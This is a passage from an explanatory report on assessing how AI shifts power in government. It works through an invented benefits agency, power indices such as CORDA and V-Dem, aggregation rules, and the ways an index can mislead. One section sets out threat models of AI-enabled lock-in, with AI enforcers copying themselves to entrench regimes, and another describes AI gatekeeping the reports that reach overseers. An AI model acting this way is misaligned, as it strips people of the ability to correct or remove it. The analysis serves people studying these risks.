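SyRI was also easy to switch off because it only suggested whom to investigate. Investigators could go back to their older methods while benefits continued. Judges might be more reluctant to stop a system that decides 80,000 claims nobody else can handle, or they might give the government so long to comply that little changes. An agency that has lost its staff may therefore be harder to challenge in court, even if claimants have the same legal rights as before.

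### Failures that nobody sees

Citizens can't challenge a failure they don't know about. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that capable, highly digital governments may keep AI failures out of public view by handling them through internal procedures. Niu compares AI systems to officials at China's Tang court who began as the emperor's messengers. They gained the authority to decide which reports reached him first, and eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. The emperor kept the right to dismiss them, but he depended on them to learn what was going wrong.

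Niu looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. A United Nations index measures how much each government does through online services, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press reports, shows whether an AI failure was publicly recorded in a given country and year. Niu compared each country with itself over time. When a country's score was 0.1 higher, the chance of any recorded incident in the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. In years with at least one incident, however, the score had no clear relationship to the number of incidents per inhabitant.

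Niu takes this as a sign that digital administration raises the threshold at which failures become public, but acknowledges that these governments might be safer. A bureaucracy's record would be empty whether it hid all its failures or prevented them. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show that a long quiet period can precede a disaster in a highly digital state, but two cases can't show how often this happens.

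The data are also thin. The main result comes from 80 observations and is so imprecise that there may be no association. A second method gave a statistically clearer result but could use only six of the countries, because the other four had incidents recorded either every year or never. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so about half the years had no new score. The database also includes failures by private companies, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and it is hard to see how better online public services would hide those. The study gives a reason to distrust an empty record, but it doesn't show that capable governments conceal their mistakes.

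An agency can find more failures by looking for them than by waiting for complaints. The blind review in the earlier example implied that at least 2,000 people a year wrongly lost a payment. If only 100 of them appealed, an agency that relied on appeals would miss at least 95% of these cases. Niu also proposes that welfare systems log the information they leave out when assembling each case, with a reason for each omission. A claimant's lawyer could then discover that the system had left out a doctor's letter, even if the refusal didn't mention it.

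### How power becomes locked in

A failed drill shows that an agency can't take its decisions back now, but not that the loss is permanent. Some writers worry about a more lasting loss on a much larger scale. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi define lock-in as civilisation entering, or being drawn towards, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in is reasonably likely this century.

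Researchers describe two main ways political authority could become permanent. In one, a government has artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can) enforce a constitution. Human officials die, change their minds and interpret rules differently from their predecessors, but the AI could store exact copies of itself in many places and check its current goals against an earlier version. In the other, groups settle different star systems. The distances are so great that a group might be able to defend its territory even against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of space could last indefinitely.

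MacAskill and Assadi explain how temporary power could become permanent. A dictator might at first be secure for only ten years, use that time to find ways of staying for another twenty, and acquire artificial general intelligence before those twenty years run out. The early steps would all be reversible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists technologies that could help a regime last, including AI that monitors surveillance cameras or detects lies. It also suggests that advanced AI could let two parties make agreements that remain binding even if both later regret them.

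The argument depends on technology that doesn't yet exist, and on the enforcer working as intended for a very long time. Lock-in is also hard to define. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* notes that defining it only by whether people can leave a situation misses cases where powerful people shape society and choose to keep it that way. For example, a ruler might be able to restore elections but never do so. For everyone else, the result is much the same as if elections couldn't be restored, so an assessor should ask who can take the authority back, as well as whether anyone can.

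An assessor can look for the dictator's pattern on a smaller scale by repeating the four checks. If recall would have taken six months in the first year, 12 months in the second and 24 months in the third, whoever controls the system is becoming harder to remove. The trend is especially worrying if they are causing it, for instance by dismissing the remaining officers or limiting who can sue.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying lock-in with reauthorisation clauses, which would make major international laws and treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Parliament could do the same for the benefits agency's system by making its legal basis expire every five years unless renewed. This would shift the burden of winning a vote from the system's opponents to its supporters. But if the agency still had only 40 officers when the vote came, ending the system would make 130,000 people wait,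 so most members would probably renew it. The agency would therefore need to run its drill and hire any officers it lacked at least two years before each vote.

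## Combining the measures into an index or a profile

Before voting on whether to renew the benefits agency's system, members of Parliament would read the results of a trial, a blind review, a coalition count, a contract review and a drill. An index would combine these results into a single score, which many members would prefer, while a profile would report each measure separately in its own units.

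A single score is easy to remember and compare. V-Dem (2026), a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy worldwide, publishes 531 indicators and 251 indices, but the campaign group Democracy Without Borders could sum up the institute's latest report in one sentence: 74% of the world's population now live in autocracies.

A profile reports each measure separately, so it hides less than a single score. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Technical Procedures Guide, Version 9* explains that the organisation scores 174 countries on separate attributes of democracy and publishes no overall score. To give the benefits agency one score, somebody would have to decide how many blocked ideas are as bad as an extra month of waiting for claimants. A profile leaves that judgement to Parliament, although each member can then cite only the measure that supports their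 position.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed in 2025 to track how AI changes the power that different groups have over one another. Like Dahl, they treat power as a relation between two actors, and they agree with Baldwin that no single figure can describe a company's power over everybody. For each pair, they would record actor A's power over actor B as a vector, here a list with six entries:

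(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four come from Dahl, though the paper calls the amount of power "degree". The paper describes the last one inconsistently, as B's cost of complying with A in the text and as B's cost of refusing in a diagram. These can differ a good deal. When the invented agency's supplier forbids it to judge from claimants' letters whether they are exaggerating, complying costs the agency 4 million in lost savings, while refusing costs it 6 million to switch supplier.

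Kim and colleagues propose starting with four groups of actors: academia, civil society (including the public), the technology sector and government. For example, technology companies have power over academia because they hire its researchers and fund its projects, and civil society has power over companies because it can audit their systems and take them to court. Since each group can have power over each of the others, four groups need 12 vectors, with 72 entries in all. Splitting the technology sector into ten companies, which the paper suggests as an option, would raise that to 156 vectors and 936 entries.

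The groups are too broad to show some important shifts in authority. Ministers, caseworkers and judges all belong to "government", so if a minister tripled their power over back-pain claims by replacing caseworkers, every vector would stay the same. Kim and colleagues warn that none of the groups is uniform and want experts to settle the final list.

Their definition of power is also narrower than Dahl's formula, because they count an effect only if it goes in a direction A wants. The index might therefore miss the unintended effects of a software update.

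Kim and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Facilitators would recruit experts from all four groups. They would first ask whether the index makes sense at all, and in later rounds ask which actors, indicators and data to use and who should publish the results. After each round, the experts would see a summary of everyone's views and could revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is useful because a charity's representative might otherwise defer to a famous researcher from an AI company. Stable answers can still be wrong, for example if a panel settles on an indicator mainly because the data for it already exist.

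For the rest of the work, Kim and colleagues follow a 2008 handbook by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It divides the making of an index into ten steps:

1. Develop a theoretical framework.
2. Select the data.
3. Fill in missing data.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
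7. Test how far the result depends on the choices made so far.
8. Go back to the data to see which indicators drive the score.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results.

Kim and colleagues completed the first step and planned how experts could help with the others, but their paper contains no weights, measurements or scores. They hope to publish a power profile for each group and a written report alongside the numbers for each pair, which would make the finished product closer to a profile than its name suggests. They don't want the disparities to fall to zero, because a government should have more power than a company to pass regulations.

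### What other frameworks count

V-Dem's main indices would miss most of what happened at the invented agency. None of the items V-Dem lists as inputs to its indices mentions AI, automated decisions or software suppliers. The closest ones cover whether officials apply the law impartially, whether other bodies oversee the executive and whether people have access to justice. Experts might lower a country's score for impartial administration after a scandal like Robodebt, but they would have little reason to lower it when the software was first introduced.

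Most of these scores come from country experts, and V-Dem typically has five or more of them rate each indicator. Maerz and Weidmann point out in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* that the experts don't record the facts behind their scores. If the score for impartial administration did fall, a reader couldn't tell whether software was the reason.

One question in the V-Dem codebook comes closer to testing the claim that developers' rules bind the state. V-Dem asks experts whose approval the head of government customarily seeks before making important decisions on domestic policy. The possible answers include a foreign power, the military and a religious body. An expert who thought an AI company had this role would have to choose "other" and name the company in a text box.

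V-Dem's experts also identify groups whose loss of support would substantially increase the chance that a regime falls, which is close to the idea of citizen leverage. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues present a dataset of these groups for about 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. It ends before ChatGPT's release, but if rulers are coming to need fewer people, an updated version might show that workers or soldiers are no longer counted.

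In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power, each with its own organisations, and argues that none can be reduced to the others. This helps an assessor avoid treating a company's wealth as military power. Mann had earlier distinguished what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone from their ability to get decisions carried out across the country. The minister's greater control over back-pain claims is a gain in the ability to carry out decisions. Mann's categories can show what kind of power has shifted, but they provide no scale for measuring how much.

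Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, draw partly on Mann but count some AI systems as actors alongside people, the state and enterprises. They use a grid of 20 cells to show how each of the four can use five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (control of information), narrative (influence over how people interpret it), authoritative and physical. They fill the cells with examples instead of scores. They don't claim that AI is conscious or a person. By their test, a system is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it.

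The result of that test depends on who is trying to bypass the system. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and set grades with an algorithm that marked down students from disadvantaged schools. No student could bypass it, but ministers dropped it within days of publishing the results and used teachers' assessments instead. The benefits agency would find its own system much harder to bypass, because the 40 officers it has left can't decide most of its claims.

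An assessor who counts AI as an actor can record a loss of human control from which no person gains. Kim and colleagues' four groups do not cover such a loss. But counting AI as an actor can also draw attention away from whoever owns the system and writes its instructions.

The online dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, and news about gradual disempowerment. Readers have to weigh the indicators themselves. Like any count of AI use, each indicator needs to be paired with a measure of what people can still decide.

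### A pilot index of 27 countries

A pilot index called CORDA has followed the OECD and JRC steps far enough to produce scores. It rates how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. The scores cover five drivers: economic inequality, the information environment, splits within the elite, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarisation. CORDA's designers collected 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of democracy, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Higher scores mean less vulnerability.

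Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten countries were all liberal democracies. But three-quarters of the indicators measure democratic health, and the designers included them so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same level of AI. The ranking therefore follows largely from the index's design and is weak evidence that democratic institutions protect a country against AI.

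The pattern across drivers is more informative. Polarisation was always the weakest driver in the top two-thirds of countries and almost never the weakest in the bottom third. Countries that mix democratic and authoritarian features did comparatively badly on economic inequality and state capacity. The polarisation result should be treated with caution because its indicators are not very consistent with each other and may not measure a single thing.

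CORDA treats AI as a tool and leaves out its use within the executive branch. Two countries could therefore get the same score even if only one let AI make its benefits decisions. The designers recognise this gap and want to work on it, and on the ways AI might help democracy.

The common scale also has a drawback, because each score depends on the other cases in the index. CORDA uses a standard method that sets the worst value to 0 and the best to 1, with the others in between. Suppose three agencies would need 2, 6 and 24 months to take their decisions back from a machine. The 6-month agency scores (24 − 6)/(24 − 2), or 0.82. If a fourth agency that needs 60 months joins the index, the 6-month agency's score rises to (60 − 6)/(60 − 2), or 0.93, even though its own time hasn't changed.

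CORDA also deducts no points for missing data. Its designers chose this rule because data are scarce, and they list it as a limitation. In a permanent index, the rule would give governments a reason to withhold figures that make them look bad.

### How the averaging rule decides the ranking

New Zealand ranks tenth in CORDA when the designers use the ordinary average of the five drivers' scores, and nineteenth when they use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. CORDA's ranking was almost always stable when they changed other choices, such as the weights.

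Two invented countries show why this matters. Country X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three safeguards, and country Y scores 0.6 on each. The arithmetic mean of X's scores is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.63

and the geometric mean is

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

Both means are 0.60 for Y, so X is ahead by the arithmetic mean and well behind by the geometric mean. The table also includes two other rules.

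| Rule | Country X | Country Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 | X |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.60 | Y |
| Half arithmetic mean, half product | 0.36 | 0.41 | Y |
| Weakest safeguard only | 0.10 | 0.60 | Y |

The arithmetic mean suits safeguards that can replace one another. If claimants can challenge a refusal either before a tribunal or through an ombudsman, a strong tribunal can make up for a weak ombudsman. But a right to appeal is of little use to people who never learn that the agency has refused them. When each safeguard depends on the others like this, the geometric mean is better, because a low score on one pulls down the whole result. X's geometric mean is 0.43, which may still be too high if the weak safeguard makes the other two useless. In that case, the weakest safeguard's score is a better measure.

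V-Dem's index of electoral democracy is half a weighted average of five components and half their product, a compromise that Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-Dem Methodology v16*. The product reflects the view that universal suffrage counts for little if elections are fraudulent. The average reflects the view that a country which denies some people the vote is less undemocratic if they can still organise, strike and read independent newspapers. Coppedge and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections, with Italy under Mussolini.

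For V-Dem, the choice of formula has little effect on how countries compare, because countries that score well on one component mostly score well on the others. The official formula's correlation with several alternatives is between 0.94 and 0.99. Measures of AI and authority may not be so closely correlated. An agency can easily have a full legal right to end its contract but no staff to do the contractor's work.

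None of the rules in the table fits every case. Taking decisions back, for example, requires a legal right and either staff or another supplier, so the score should be the lower of two numbers: the score for the legal right, and the higher of the scores for staff and supplier. If X's weak safeguard is its staff, X scores 0.9 because another supplier can take over, but if it is the legal right, X scores 0.1. Any averaging rule that treats the three safeguards alike would give X the same score in both cases, even though X could change its arrangements quite easily in the first and would be nearly stuck in the second.

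Aggregation rules that penalize low scores also magnify errors in those scores. If X's lowest score should have been 0.05 instead of 0.1, its arithmetic mean falls by less than 0.02, but its geometric mean falls by 0.09. An assessor who uses the geometric mean should therefore check the lowest scores most carefully.

### How an index can mislead

An index can count resources as if they were power. Kim and colleagues warn against this, but they come close to doing it in their early conclusion that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They infer this from cheaper hardware, growing private investment and widely available capable models. These are only bases of power, and the hardware and models are also available to governments and charities.

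Double counting is harder to notice. At the benefits agency, an agreement rate of 98% and an override rate of 2% are the same fact, and an index that included both would give it twice the weight. Entering X's weakest safeguard twice would lower X's arithmetic mean from 0.63 to 0.50 and put X behind Y. The handbook's fourth step requires checking for pairs of indicators that always move together, which would catch the simplest cases.

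Experts may have a stake in the result. Anonymity in a Delphi panel prevents a company's representative from dominating the discussion, but the representative can still favour indicators that make the company look harmless. The people who know the benefits agency's software best may work for its supplier or hope to. The index's publisher can check for this bias by leaving out each group of experts in turn, recalculating the scores and reporting how much the scores change.

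A shared mood can also affect the judgement of experts who have no stake in the result. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, criticise most research on global democratic decline for relying largely or entirely on experts' judgement, and look at objective indicators instead. Many of the measures in an assessment of AI, such as override rates and the cost of changing supplier, are also objective. But somebody still has to decide which measures matter, and the easiest ones to count are often not the most important.

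Governments also learn to target the score. India's government aimed to reach the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and the country rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The ranking covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere in India would not have improved its position. The World Bank ended the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China and several other countries.

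The override rate would be even easier to manipulate. If the minister told the invented agency to raise it from 2% to 5% to prove that people are in charge, caseworkers could meet the target by overturning another 600 recommended refusals at random. About a tenth of the remaining recommendations are wrong, so they would correct about 60 errors and make about 540 new ones.

Whoever writes the definitions decides what counts as progress. Aguilera Briones (2026) examines this problem in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, mainly through competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and public reports suggest that OpenAI could at first decide this itself. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify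 any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate because both had signed the contract. A government that adopts a foreign index of "AI maturity" usually has no such influence over the index. Aguilera Briones argues that the government will then spend scarce public money to close a gap that outsiders defined, and that this is a particular danger in Latin America. The 19 countries in a regional AI index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI.

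Shared definitions are still useful because countries can't be compared without them. Aguilera Briones accepts this and asks only that a government be able to examine an imported standard, contest it and refuse later changes. A definition written by a national ministry can be as self-serving as a foreign one, so an assessor should find out who wrote any index's definitions, who benefits from the results, who certifies them, who hears objections and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones records these facts separately from a definition's technical quality and refuses to combine them into one score, because that would hide the disagreements. Only Aguilera Briones has applied the method so far, so it isn't clear that others would reach the same ratings.

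The benefits agency could have this problem in its contract. If the supplier defines accuracy as agreement with the caseworkers' final decisions, it can report that 98% of the recommended refusals are accurate. The figure is 88% by the blind reviewers' standard.

### A one-page profile of the benefits agency

The profile below brings together results from the earlier examples. All the figures are invented.

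| Question | Result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the AI's advice change decisions? | Caseworkers refuse 98% of the claims it flags instead of 88%, which makes 2,000 more refusals a year, or 600 more than with the old checklist | The trial covers only the 20,000 claims that the system flags |
| Do caseworkers catch its errors? | At most one in six | Reviewers may disagree about borderline claims |
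| Who has gained power inside government? | The minister's power over back-pain refusals has risen from 0.06 to 0.18 | This comes from one instruction about one condition |
| Who decides appeals? | Any three of five people, but software closes 40% of appeals before they see them | Some members may simply follow an AI-written draft |
| Who sets the options? | The software's shortlist reduces full payments from 42% to 30% of appeals | The margin of error is about six points |
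| Whose rules apply? | The supplier's rules stopped 26 of the managers' 40 ideas | Most of these never led to a dispute, so the count relies on what managers report |
| Can the agency change supplier? | Yes, for 6 million, when the contract costs 4 million a year | Nobody has tested how long the change would take |
| Can people take the work back? | The remaining officers could decide 20,000 of 100,000 claims a year, and a planned return would take two years | Their speed and accuracy without the AI may have fallen |

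A member of Parliament can see from this that removing the system at once would harm claimants and keeping it unchanged would leave most of its errors in place. The practical choice is whether to start hiring and training officers now, and an overall score such as 0.4 would not have helped with that choice.

The profile doesn't show whether the 2,000 additional refusals were right, because nobody has run the blind review on the claims from the trial. It also leaves out the supplier's power over decisions and the people who never applied because a chatbot told them they had no claim.

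The profile also doesn't show that AI caused every change it records. The agency went from 200 officers to 40, but a government that wanted to save money might have dismissed many of them anyway. And because the profile covers only one agency, it doesn't show how other agencies use AI or whether the government as a whole has become less dependent on its citizens.
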